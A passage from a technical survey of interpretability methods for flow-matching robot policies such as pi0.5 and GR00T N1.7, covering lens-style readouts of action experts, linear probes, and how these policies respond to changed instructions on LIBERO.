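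The guide mainly warns that the tools still produce plausible numbers after the meaning of those numbers has changed. In the two-action example, a reading of 0.54 is well within the range of normal commands, and a reader can't tell from the number alone that it is an average of −1 and +1.

The list of six above does not include homogeneous layers, but they matter for GR00T N1.7 because its action module alternates between cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the backbone, and self-attention layers, which do not. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, the module by default attends to the instruction only at every fourth layer. They found that the effect of changing the instruction rose and fell in step with the cross-attention layers, and they hypothesize that the architecture explains this pattern. A jump between neighbouring layers in this module may therefore reflect a change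 in layer type rather than a gradual development of the action.

### The route from the backbone to the action

The logit lens can skip a language model's later layers because every hidden state is already part of the sum that reaches the unembedding. A VLA model with a separate action expert has two such sums, one in the backbone and one in the expert, and only the expert's reaches the action output.

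In π0, image patches and words pass through the backbone's weights, while the joint angles and the noisy commands pass through the expert's. The two sets of weights interact only in the self-attention layers. For an action position $i$, with a single attention head and no normalisation, the update is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, V_j h_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the image, text, joint and action positions. The matrix $V_j$ comes from the backbone if $j$ is an image patch or a word, and from the expert otherwise. $O$ belongs to the expert, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on both hidden states. A backbone state $h_j$ thus affects the movement only after it has been multiplied by $V_j$, $O$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ and the result has passed through the expert's remaining layers.

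No fixed matrix can replace this route, because the attention weights depend on the noisy chunk, and the same backbone state therefore contributes differently at each denoising step. The backbone's hidden states also have 2,048 entries while the expert's have 1,024, so the expert's final projection cannot be applied to a vector from the backbone.

In π0, each layer of the action expert attends to the states that enter the same layer of the backbone. The eighteenth layer is the last, so no expert layer attends to the state that leaves it in the backbone, and that state has no effect on the action chunk. In an ordinary language model, the unembedding is applied to this final state. A logit lens on π0's backbone therefore uses an output layer that π0 does not use to generate movement.

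In GR00T N1, by contrast, the action module reads only the hidden states after the backbone's 12th layer. NVIDIA's researchers found that using these middle-layer states instead of final-layer ones made inference faster and raised the success rate. Earlier backbone layers affect the movement only through the 12th layer's output, which reaches the action module only through cross-attention. Here too, skipping the later layers, including those in the action module, would leave no action to decode.

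Information flows only from the backbone to the action expert. Because image and text positions cannot attend to the noisy commands, the backbone's states stay the same in every denoising step. π0 computes them once and stores the keys and values that the expert needs. On a consumer graphics card, the pass through the backbone takes 32 milliseconds and all ten passes through the expert take 27. A researcher therefore has one set of hidden states to examine in the backbone, as in a language model, and ten in the expert.

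π0.5's backbone also keeps its unembedding, which Black and colleagues continued to train after they added the action expert. A logit lens could therefore rank FAST action tokens in the backbone as it does in π0-FAST. However, the robot executes the expert's continuous chunk, and the expert cannot attend to the FAST tokens. The lens would be reading a second action output that the policy does not use to move the arm. The two outputs may often agree, since they learned from the same kind of data, but this needs to be measured.

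### The final projection

The action expert's structure is much closer to a language model's. It has its own residual stream, and every hidden state at an action position has a direct path to the output. Both π0 and π0.5 end with a linear projection that resembles an unembedding, with one row for each coordinate of a command.

What this projection gives is a velocity. In π0.5 its input also depends on the denoising step, because a small network turns $\tau$ into settings for the normalisation in every layer of the expert. In the usual form of this technique, the learned scale and shift become functions of $\tau$, so that the readout from layer $\ell$ is

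$$v^{(\ell)} = W\left(\gamma(\tau) \odot \frac{h_\ell}{\rho} + \beta(\tau)\right) + b$$

where $\rho$ is the root mean square of the state's entries. The same hidden state can therefore give one velocity at $\tau = 0.2$ and another at $\tau = 0.8$. A ten-step policy has ten versions of the readout. π0 is simpler in this respect, since it combines $\tau$ with the noisy commands at the input and has no such dependence in its output layer.

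After its last layer, GR00T N1 uses a small non-linear network with separate weights for each type of robot, rather than a single linear map. The same hidden state would therefore give different velocities with the decoders for a single arm and a humanoid. For GR00T N1.7, Jiang and colleagues list the output operations as a normalisation, an adjustment that depends on the timestep, a projection, and a mapping for the particular robot. Their action lens applies these operations to the intermediate layers anyway.

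Each action position corresponds to one moment in the chunk, and each row of the projection corresponds to one number in the robot's command at that moment. For the mobile robots in the π0.5 paper, a command has only 18 or 19 numbers, which control the joints, grippers, base and torso. No row represents a concept such as "mug" or "towards the sink".

With 19 rows, the velocity readout responds to at most 19 directions in a hidden state of 1,024 entries, apart from the state's overall size, which affects the normalisation. The other directions, more than 1,000, could hold the identity of the target object or a plan for the next ten seconds without changing the reading. A velocity readout that stays the same when the instruction changes is therefore weak evidence that the layer ignores the instruction. By contrast, GPT-2's unembedding has far more rows than the hidden state has entries, so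 almost any change to the state changes some of the logits.

Because the projection is linear, direct attribution works for velocities as it does for logits. The final action is also a sum, because it equals the starting noise plus all the steps:

$$a_{\text{final}} = \varepsilon + \delta \sum_k v_k$$

In the four-step example, this is $0.49 - 0.12 - 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.58 = 1.00$. The last step contributes the most, but the starting noise had already determined which action would result. Attribution across denoising steps therefore shows how much each step adds to the movement's final value, but not necessarily what determined the action.

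### Missing probabilities and uncertain targets

A velocity is a list of numbers that does not include probabilities. In the two-action example, a reader who knows that only −1 and +1 are possible can calculate from the estimate of 0.54 that their probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77. Without that knowledge, 0.54 could equally mean that the policy is certain of a movement of 0.54.

The policy represents a distribution only through its response to different starting noise. If two actions were equally likely, generating 1,000 chunks from 1,000 noise samples would produce each action roughly half the time. This gives the distribution of final movements, but not what a particular layer would have predicted.

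Repeated passes also make "early" ambiguous, because a hidden state can come from an early layer or an early denoising step. For each command in a chunk, π0.5's 18 expert layers and ten steps give 180 hidden states, with no single order from early to late. Layer 3 in the ninth step receives a nearly finished movement, while layer 18 in the first step receives pure noise.

The policy also passes far fewer numbers from one step to the next than from one layer to the next. Each layer passes on a vector of 1,024 numbers for each action position. After the last layer, the policy keeps only the updated command, which has 18 or 19 numbers, and recomputes the rest of the expert's state in the next step. If the expert had computed which mug to pick up, it would have to recover this from the backbone and the noisy chunk at each step.

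It is also harder to tell whether a reading is correct. The target velocity in training depends on which noise and action produced the mixture. At $x = 0.3$ in the example, the target is either 1.4 or −2.6, so even a perfect network has an average squared error of about 2.85. Comparing a layer's estimate with the demonstrated action does not solve this, because the other action was just as good.

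It is more useful to compare a layer's velocity with the network's own final velocity at the same step, which is always available. This is like comparing a logit lens reading with the model's final distribution. It measures how close the layer is to the last one, whose velocity may itself be an average.

Comparing estimated actions creates another problem, because the formula adds the noisy chunk $x$ to every reading. Suppose a layer contains no useful information and its velocity reading is 0. At $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate is then $x$, which is already 90% action and 10% noise. If the action is +1, the estimate typically misses it by about 0.14. Almost any layer will therefore seem to predict the action well late in denoising. Comparing velocities avoids this problem, as does comparing each estimate with $x$ alone.

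### Text diffusion as a contrast

Unlike language models, flow-matching policies have no vocabulary and need several passes. Text diffusion models help to separate these two differences, because they have a vocabulary but also need several passes. In a common type, the answer starts as a row of masked positions. Each pass gives every masked position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the model fills in some of the positions before the next pass.

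These models have an unembedding, so the logit lens can read any layer in any pass as words with probabilities. Repeated passes still cause some difficulty. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers and both positions are masked. The model then gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. Choosing each word separately would produce a wrong combination, such as "New Angeles", half the time.

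This resembles the averaging problem in robot policies but is much less severe. The reading shows all four words, so a researcher can see that there are several options, but not which words belong together. Once the model has filled in "New", the next pass can give nearly all the probability to "York". The loss of names and probabilities therefore seems a more serious obstacle for a lens than the number of passes. For the same reason, the policies in Reuss's overview that denoise discrete action tokens should be easier to read than π0.5.

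*Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* describes a text model of this kind that lacks the advantage at some steps. The model uses flow matching to turn noise into a continuous representation of an answer. The prompt stays fixed while the answer changes, much as a robot's observation stays fixed while π0 refines an action chunk. The model's estimate of the clean answer is again an average, and the average of two answers' representations may not represent either answer.

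OpenVLA-OFT runs in one pass, so its readings are easier to put in order than π0.5's. It has no vocabulary, though, unlike a masked text diffusion model, which has one but needs multiple passes.

| Output head | Direct path to the output | Final map | What the outputs name | Probabilities | Passes | What a reading can be checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-2) | From every layer | Fixed and linear after normalisation | Words and word pieces | Yes | 1 per token | Final distribution or actual next token |
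| Action tokens (OpenVLA) | From every layer | Fixed and linear after normalisation | Bins of movement | Yes | 1 per token | Final distribution or demonstrated bin |
| Regression (OpenVLA-OFT) | From every layer, at the action positions | Fixed but non-linear | Coordinates of a command | No | 1 per chunk | Final output or demonstrated command |
| Masked text diffusion | From every layer within a pass | Usually fixed and linear after normalisation | Words and word pieces | Yes, separately for each position | Several | Final distribution in the same pass or the completed text |
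| Flow matching (π0) | Only from the action expert | Fixed and linear after normalisation | Coordinates of a velocity | No | 10 per chunk | Final velocity in the same step |
| Flow matching (π0.5) | Only from the action expert | Linear after a normalisation that depends on the step | Coordinates of a velocity | No | 10 per chunk | Final velocity in the same step |
| Flow matching (GR00T N1) | Only from the action module | Non-linear and specific to the robot | Coordinates of a velocity | No | 4 per chunk | Final velocity in the same step |
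| Diffusion that predicts noise | Only from the network that does the denoising | Depends on the design | Coordinates of the noise | No | Often 10 to 100 per chunk | Final noise prediction in the same step |

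## Decoding every layer and denoising step with the action head itself

The final projection of a flow-matching policy can turn the hidden state of any action-expert layer into a velocity, because all these states have the same length. Jiang and colleagues' action lens uses this to apply each policy's own frozen output operations, its native readout, after every layer of every denoising step, without training a probe. They measured how much the decoded outputs changed when only the instruction changed.

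### The procedure

The lens reads the action positions. Suppose the policy receives instruction $q$, and let $h_q^{(s,\ell)}$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ of denoising step $s$. The native readout $R_s$ turns this state into a velocity:

$$v_q^{(s,\ell)} = R_s\big(h_q^{(s,\ell)}\big)$$

The readout has an index for the step because some policies adjust their last normalisation to the time $\tau$. The lens then moves the current noisy chunk $x_q^{(s)}$ by one step:

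$$\hat x_q^{(s,\ell)} = x_q^{(s)} + \delta\, v_q^{(s,\ell)}$$

The step coefficient $\delta$, including its sign, comes from the policy's own update rule, so it doesn't matter whether time runs from noise to action or from action to noise. At the last layer, $\hat x$ is the chunk the policy passes to its next step. At an earlier layer, it is the chunk that would result if the remaining layers of that step added nothing.

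Finally, the lens compares the result with the reading for the original instruction at the same layer and step. For a chunk of $H$ commands with seven numbers each, the mean squared difference is

$$D_q^{(s,\ell)} = \frac{1}{7H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{7}\big(\hat x_{q,i,c}^{(s,\ell)} - \hat x_{\text{orig},i,c}^{(s,\ell)}\big)^2$$

The values are in each policy's normalised units, not in centimetres or degrees.

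Jiang and colleagues applied the lens to π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, policies that also learn how the scene will change. One, LingBot-VA, learns to predict future video frames together with its actions. The other, FastWAM, also trains on video but does not predict future frames when it controls a robot.

| Policy | Denoising steps | Layers per step | Readings per chunk | Commands compared | Native readout |
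|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 18 | 180 | 10 | Normalisation adjusted to the step, then the action projection |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 16 | Normalisation adjusted to the step, the output projection, then a mapping for the LIBERO robot |
| FastWAM | 10 | 30 | 300 | 32 | The trained action head that the policy normally uses |
| LingBot-VA | 10 | 30 | 300 | 16 (12 in the first chunk) | Normalisation adjusted to the step, then the action projection |

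For each policy, they recorded one successful attempt at a LIBERO-Object task, in which the robot picks up a named grocery item and places it in a basket. They saved the policy's inputs every time it planned a new chunk. Then they reran each of these planning moments with three other instructions. One named an object that was not in the scene, one named another visible object, and one was a random sentence. (Their templates can produce sentences such as "Find the rusty trophy and bring it to the volcano.")

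The camera images, the robot's state, any stored history and the starting noise stayed the same, and the robot never executed the new chunks. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the words, because if the robot had carried out each instruction separately, it would soon have been in different places, and the different images could have changed the readings.

### Results on four policies

In all four policies, the random sentence generally changed the readings most, followed by the other visible object and then the absent one. The gaps between the three generally widened at later denoising steps, though this varied by layer and model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the instruction affects the intermediate action predictions. They treat the readings as a diagnostic of the hidden states, not as calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

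Wulff and Cangelosi found that naming an object that was not in the scene had a similarly weak effect, using a different method and far more data. They used 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks and estimated how much each layer's response to a changed instruction affected the predicted velocity. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing a noun with a synonym. In π0.5, it had less effect than changing the verb.

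The order of the three instructions is otherwise less certain. The lens results come from one rollout per policy, with one instruction of each kind, so quirks of the task or of a particular sentence could have affected them. The random sentence changes the instruction's length and grammar as well as its meaning. Testing a paraphrase would show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar wording alone.

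To create absent-noun instructions for LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues replace every word that appears in a list of 45 object names. The list contains "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "orange juice", so in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", the rule would replace only "basket". If the lens experiment applied this rule to such a task, the absent-noun instruction, which had the smallest effect, still named the correct object.

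Each published value is also an average over all the planning moments in a rollout, so it hides differences between phases of the task. The object's name may matter a great deal while the model is selecting where to move the gripper, and hardly at all once the gripper is carrying the ketchup to the basket.

### What a difference between readings means

The lens squares the differences, so a change of 0.1 towards the milk counts the same as a change of 0.1 away from it. A large difference therefore does not mean that the policy is moving towards the newly named object. Jiang and colleagues point out this limit, since in their robot trials the policies mostly still went for the original object. A directional measure would be more useful. Three of the seven numbers in a command describe the gripper's change in position, so a researcher could use them to measure how much of the change points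 towards the new object.

The average over coordinates can hide the direction in another way. Suppose the normalised gripper value is −1 for open and 1 for closed, and a new instruction makes π0.5 close the gripper one command earlier. This changes one of the 70 numbers in the chunk by 2 and gives a mean squared difference of 0.057. Shifting all three position coordinates by 0.1 in all ten commands gives only 0.004, so a small change in gripper timing could outweigh a change in the arm's direction.

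The equations also imply, though Jiang and colleagues do not say so, that $\hat x$ is the next noisy chunk and is a finished action only at the last denoising step. After the first of ten steps, it is still mostly noise. Comparing two instructions at the first step cancels the noise they share, but a single reading from that step is not a movement the robot could make.

The formula $x + (1-\tau)v$ from the previous section would instead estimate the finished action. In the example with two equally likely actions, the policy's noisy action halfway through was 0.30 and its velocity was 0.47. With a step of 0.25, the action lens would return 0.42, while the estimated finished action is 0.54.

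Such estimates are often good enough to control a robot, at least when they come from the last layer. In *ProbeFlow*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with Evo-1, a flow-matching policy. Their method computes the velocity at the start, moves halfway along it and computes the velocity again. If the two velocities point in nearly the same direction, the method covers the remaining time with the second one and uses the result as the action. Otherwise it starts again with smaller steps.

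On MetaWorld, a simulation benchmark with 50 tasks, this method succeeded in 83.2% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for the usual 50 steps. The average numbers of steps and network evaluations imply that about 70% of chunks took the shortcut. When Fang and colleagues took two equal steps for every chunk, success fell to 68.5%. The halfway estimate is therefore often a usable movement, and comparing the two velocities helps to find the cases where it isn't. In the two-action example, the velocities point in opposite directions, so the method would reject the shortcut.

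Another consequence of the equations concerns the growth of the gaps at later steps. The difference between two readings has two parts:

$$\hat x_q - \hat x_{\text{orig}} = (x_q - x_{\text{orig}}) + \delta\,(v_q - v_{\text{orig}})$$

All instructions start from the same noise, so the first part is zero at the first step. After that, the noisy chunk changes differently under each instruction, and the differences accumulate. Because the chunks can differ by then, Jiang and colleagues compare the same layer and step along each instruction's own path, but matching the steps does not remove the accumulated difference.

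Suppose a new instruction changes the final velocity by 1 in every coordinate at each of ten steps. This would happen if both instructions led along straight paths to different actions. Now compare the last layer with an early layer whose velocity reading does not respond to the instruction at all:

| Denoising step | Difference at the last layer | Difference at the unresponsive layer |
|---|---|---|
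| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

At the last layer, the measured difference grows a hundredfold, although the instruction has the same effect on the velocity at each step. By the tenth step, the difference at the unresponsive layer is 81% of the difference at the last layer. If another instruction changed the velocity by 2 instead of 1, its measured difference at the last layer would be four times as large, and the gap between the two instructions would grow from 0.03 to 3. The measure itself therefore produces some of the widening that Jiang and colleagues observed, but we can't tell how much from their results.

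The step size also affects comparisons between policies. GR00T N1.7 takes four denoising steps and π0.5 takes ten, so the same difference in velocity at the first step gives a value 6.25 times as large in GR00T N1.7.

Comparing velocities alone would remove the explicit first part and the effect of the step size, but it would not completely remove the inherited difference, because the action expert also takes the noisy chunk as input, which affects its hidden states. A cleaner test would pair both instructions with the same noisy chunk at every step, such as the one produced by the original instruction, so that any difference in velocity would come from the words. The existing results meet this condition at the first step, so the first-step readings are the easiest to interpret.

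Even there, a difference at an early layer does not establish that the layer holds a partial action. The projection responds to a few directions in the hidden state, which describe movement at the last layer but may have another role at layer 3. For π0.5, the seven relevant rows would capture about 0.7% of the squared change in a 1,024-dimensional state even if their directions were random. Once attention has brought in any information about the instruction, the lens will almost certainly show some difference.

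Replacing the projection with random ones of the same size would show whether the native readout is more sensitive than chance. The published results also compare instructions only within the same layer, not each layer with the last, so they do not show whether the readings get closer to the policy's output in later layers.

### Do flow-matching heads make probes necessary?

Flow-matching heads have no unembedding, but the action lens can read the action expert's layers without trained probes. The doubts about early layers also apply to the logit lens, and they justify testing the readings but not calling the method impossible.

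The readings show only movement, so a researcher still needs another method, such as a probe trained on labels, to find out whether a hidden state identifies the milk or the ketchup.

The action lens provides no readout for the backbone, because the expert's projection does not apply to the backbone's hidden states. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* distinguishes cases where a language-model tool is safe to use, needs a small adaptation or needs re-engineering. By this standard, the logit lens seems to need a small adaptation for the action expert and a larger one for the backbone.

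One way to decode an intermediate layer of the backbone is to run the action expert on its hidden states. Izzo, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* to make policies faster. They stop the backbone at an intermediate layer and pass its hidden states through one extra trained transformer layer. The skipped layers' key and value matrices then turn the result into the inputs the action expert expects, and the expert produces an action chunk as usual.

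According to Izzo and colleagues, *A1* (2026) presents a policy that stops the backbone and the expert at the same layer. The policy compares the action predictions from successive stopping points and exits once they agree. Its developers designed and trained it around one particular architecture, so we can't infer from its success how well an ordinary policy would work if stopped early.

A version without training could be based on the method of Izzo and colleagues. A researcher could replace every later backbone state with the state after layer 6, compute the keys and values from it, and run the expert normally. Like the logit lens, this assumes that the later backbone layers add nothing. The result would be a complete action chunk, but it would depend on everything the expert computes, so it would show what the policy does with an unfinished backbone rather than what layer 6 contains by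 itself. Both this version and its use for interpretation remain proposals.

### A learned translator for each layer and step

The tuned lens for language models suggests an obvious improvement. Before applying the native readout, a learned matrix and constant could convert an intermediate state of the action expert to the coordinates of the final one:

$$v^{(s,\ell)} = R_s\big(A_{\ell,s}\,h^{(s,\ell)} + b_{\ell,s}\big)$$

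The training loss would be the squared difference from the policy's final velocity at the same denoising step. π0.5 would need 170 translators, one for each of the 17 layers below the last at each of ten steps. Their matrices would have about 178 million entries in total, more than half the number of parameters in the action expert. Sharing one translator per layer across all steps would reduce this to 18 million but might reduce accuracy somewhat.

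No published work appears to have built such a lens. The closest existing design comes from Izzo and colleagues, who argue that the action head cannot use intermediate states directly because the policy learned to predict velocities only from its final layer. They therefore add a trained transformer layer after each of layers 6, 9, 12, 14 and 16 of π0.5's action expert. Each added layer starts as a copy of the policy's layer at that depth, and the original action head converts its output into a velocity. The rest of the policy stays frozen.

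These additions make the policy faster, but they would be too powerful as a lens because a full transformer layer can combine information from several action positions and do some of the work of the layers it replaces. The added layer is also trained to match both the policy's own velocity, with a loss weight of 0.5, and the velocity given by the demonstration, with a weight of 1. An action lens should instead learn only from the policy's own output, as the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does.

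In the speed results, the policy worked with a shallower action expert on MetaWorld's box-closing task but needed more of the backbone. On a task of pushing with a stick, the reverse was true. The depth at which a usable movement appears seems to depend on the task, so a map from one LIBERO-Object rollout may not apply to others.

Like the tuned lens for text, a tuned action lens could output an answer that the model has not yet computed. The risk may be greater on LIBERO, where the scene largely determines the movement in many tasks. The translator could learn to recognise the scene and return the usual movement. Even the constant $b_{\ell,s}$ would capture the average final velocity at that step. Researchers should therefore compare the lens with one that uses only the constant, and test it on scenes in which the instruction changes what the robot does.

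### A Jacobian from any layer to the velocity

The Jacobian lens would use derivatives instead of training. For robot policies, these derivatives could lead straight to the velocity:

$$J_{\ell,s} = \frac{\partial v^{(s)}}{\partial h^{(s,\ell)}}$$

Here $v^{(s)}$ is the policy's final velocity at step $s$. The calculation would take fairly little compute because a velocity has few numbers. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the ten commands contain 70 relevant numbers, so 70 backward passes at one denoising step would give the derivatives for every layer. This would also work for the backbone, even if its hidden states differ in length from the expert's, because the derivative passes through the attention between the two.

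The averaging that works for text could fail here, because the derivative varies with the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes. In a language model, a direction for "spider" may make "legs" more likely in most contexts. But strengthening the direction for "mug" should move the gripper left when the mug is on the left and right when it is on the right. If the derivatives are −0.4 and +0.4 in equally many scenes, they average to zero, and the lens would miss the information that connects the instruction to the movement.

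A separate Jacobian for each scene would avoid this. It would be best suited to comparing two instructions:

$$v_q - v_{\text{orig}} \approx J\,(h_q - h_{\text{orig}})$$

Multiplying $J$ by a single state would leave out any constant part of the velocity. This omission matters little when ranking words, but a movement must have the right size as well as the right direction. Subtracting two states avoids the problem because the constant part cancels.

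No one seems to have built this version either, but Wulff and Cangelosi tested a closely related approximation. They ran each policy once with the original instruction and once with a changed one. In activation patching, they copied a layer's result from the original run into the other run and measured how the error in the predicted velocity changed. Attribution patching estimates this effect from a derivative, without rerunning the policy for each layer.

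The estimates agreed closely with the measured effects for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). The approximation usually underestimated the effects. When the change to the instruction reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right", the approximation gave values near zero or slightly positive at four layers of π0.5 where patching had a clearly negative effect. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to only 0.251.

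These results give serious reason to doubt that a Jacobian lens would work on π0.5, but they do not settle the question. Wulff and Cangelosi used a derivative to approximate the change in a squared error, and that approximation can be wrong even if the velocity responds exactly linearly to patching. Suppose the velocity is 0.1 too high and patching lowers it by 0.3. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the derivative predicts that it will fall by 0.06. A Jacobian of the velocity would have correctly predicted the change of −0.3. Applying that Jacobian to the same patches and comparing the predicted velocities with the real ones would show how much of the disagreement comes from the policy rather than the squared error.

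## Probes in place of a lens, and tests of whether the model uses what they find

The action lens shows only movements and cannot read the backbone of a flow-matching policy, so researchers also train probes. A linear probe is a linear map from hidden states to labels the researcher chooses, such as an object's name or the gripper's height.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has collected $N$ hidden states with $d$ entries each. The states form the rows of a matrix $X$, and their labels form the rows of a matrix $Y$. Ridge regression, a common way to train a probe, looks for the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

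$$\|XW + \mathbf{1}b^\top - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have a mean of zero, the solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

For example, if two states have a single entry each, −1 and +1, and their labels are the same numbers, the weight is $2/(2+\lambda)$, which is 1 without the penalty and 0.5 at $\lambda = 2$. To predict a category, such as one of ten objects, the researcher writes each label as nine zeros and a 1 in the correct object's place. The probe predicts the object with the highest score.

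A lens uses a map that the model already has, or one fitted to the model's own output. The tuned lens is in effect a constrained probe whose labels are the model's final predictions. With an ordinary probe, the researcher chooses the labels and trains a map to predict them, so the probe can recover information that the model does not use. For example, a policy might have two entries in its hidden state. The first determines how far the gripper moves. The second is +1 when the instruction names the milk and −1 when it names the ketchup, but the policy never uses it. A probe on the second entry would identify the object every time, yet reversing that entry's sign would not change the movement.

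A probe may also memorise its training examples. With 60 examples and 2,048 entries per state, a linear map can almost always fit any set of labels exactly, including random ones. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on examples that were not used in training.

A probe can still score well on held-out examples by memorising words that also appeared in its training set. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, so that "mug" might always be 3 and "push" always 7. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, its success is weak evidence about how the model organises information.

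Many studies average the hidden states over positions (mean pooling) before training the probe. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is +1 at an image patch that shows a mug and −1 at a patch that shows a bowl. The left and right patches then hold +1 and −1 if the mug is on the left, and −1 and +1 if it is on the right. The average is 0 in both cases, so a probe on the average cannot recover the mug's position, while a probe on the left patch alone is always right. A failed probe on pooled states is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from the hidden states.

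### Robot states and commands

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes on four policies. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another collection of robot demonstrations. At each layer of the backbone, they averaged the hidden states over all positions and trained separate probes for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and for the corresponding commands. They did not probe the action experts.

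On held-out data, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. Commands were harder to recover than states on every model and dataset. The scores for commands fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while those for states hardly changed. Buurmeijer's team suggests that policies trained on LIBERO may learn a fairly rigid mapping from state to action, and that commands recorded on real robots are noisier.

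Flow matching is another reason to expect lower scores for commands. A flow-matching policy's movement depends partly on the starting noise, which the backbone never receives, so a probe on the backbone can at best predict an average movement.

High scores for states may also be less meaningful than they seem. If a policy's backbone receives the robot's joint readings as input, the probe may only be recovering that input. OpenVLA is more informative because it received one image and no joint readings, so the position information in its hidden states must have come from the image. The published scores are also somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever layer did best on the held-out data. Having frames from one episode in both the training and test sets can also inflate scores, because the test frames then closely resemble training frames. Holding out whole episodes, as Jeong and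 colleagues did with OpenVLA-OFT, avoids this.

### The object named in the instruction

Jiang and colleagues used probes to test whether a policy retains the identity of the object it has been told to pick up. They wrote six instructions for each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, one per object, which gave 60 combinations of scene and instruction. They averaged the hidden states over the instruction's tokens and trained ridge probes at each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning on robot data. A smaller set from a real robot had 36 combinations.

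The probes identified the object almost perfectly in both policies, before and after fine-tuning. This is a weak test, because the instruction names the object. Every instruction has the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and only the object's name changes. The average of the word embeddings is therefore different for each object, and for a given object it is the same in every scene. A probe on that average should score close to 100% before the policy has computed anything.

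A control task, which gives the objects random labels, would show the same problem. With ten objects and ten labels, this only shuffles the columns of $Y$, so the probe would do equally well on the real and random labels, and its selectivity would be zero.

A probe on the same hidden states also identified the scene almost perfectly, which is more informative. Each name occurs in six of the ten scenes, so the words alone do not determine the scene, and information from the image must have reached the instruction positions. A better probe of language grounding would combine name and scene by predicting where the named object is, in layouts the probe did not see in training. It could succeed only if the policy had connected the word "milk" with the carton in the picture.

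*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for five VLA models. A linear probe on the late layers classified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy, but here too the answer was already in the input.

### Behaviour when the instruction changes

The probe results look quite different beside the robots' behaviour. Jiang and colleagues left each LIBERO-Object scene unchanged and asked for another object that was visible and within reach. They counted which object the robot clearly approached or tried to handle:

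| Policy | Approached the newly requested object | Approached the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

Real robots behaved similarly. The robot went for the original object in 80.8% of trials with π0.5 and in 94.2% with GR00T N1.7. The new object's name was perfectly readable in both policies' hidden states, but it usually didn't change which object the robot went for.

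It would be wrong to conclude that these policies ignore language altogether. Wulff and Cangelosi cite the March 2026 version of the paper by Grant's team for the claim that fine-tuned policies are effectively vision-only. The current version reports large losses when the prompt is empty. For π0.5, they can be set beside the losses that Jiang's team found with random sentences:

| LIBERO suite | Correct instruction (Grant and colleagues) | Empty prompt (Grant and colleagues) | Original instruction (Jiang and colleagues) | Random sentence (Jiang and colleagues) |
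|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 98.2% | 64.9% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 98.8% | 66.4% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 11.7% |
| Long | 86.4% | 56.6% | 92.4% | 78.6% |

In both studies, removing the real instruction hurts performance, most of all in LIBERO-Goal. Their results differ most on LIBERO-Object. An empty prompt may be further from the training data than a random sentence. The studies also used different copies of π0.5 and different starting conditions. Grant and colleagues ran all 50 episodes of each task from one fixed layout.

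Results also depend heavily on the policy. With an empty prompt in LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of episodes, while the success rate of SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy, fell from 89.2% to zero. An empty prompt therefore makes little difference to OpenVLA-OFT in this suite, but this does not hold for VLA models in general.

A drop in success does not show that a policy understands the instruction either. In all four policies Jiang tested on LIBERO-Object, a random sentence reduced success on the original task more than a request for a different object did. GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in 90.9% of trials when asked for a different object, but in only 52.8% when given a random sentence. If the policy chose its target from the instruction, the valid request should have reduced success on the original task more than the random sentence did. Much of the drop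 with random sentences is probably a reaction to unfamiliar text.

Two more results from Grant and colleagues suggest the same thing. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. They also changed the object's name while keeping the scene fixed, and recorded where the gripper ended up. In LIBERO-Object, the name explained only 5.7% of the variance in the gripper's final position, and the effect was not statistically significant. They interpret this to mean that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but does not use it to decide where to go.

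The design of the suites offers a plausible explanation. Each LIBERO-Object scene has one target in the demonstrations, so a policy can learn the task without connecting the name to the object. LIBERO-Goal pairs the same scene with different goals, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training the same policy with one target per scene and with several, and comparing how it responds to a changed request.

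### Attention and the organisation of hidden states

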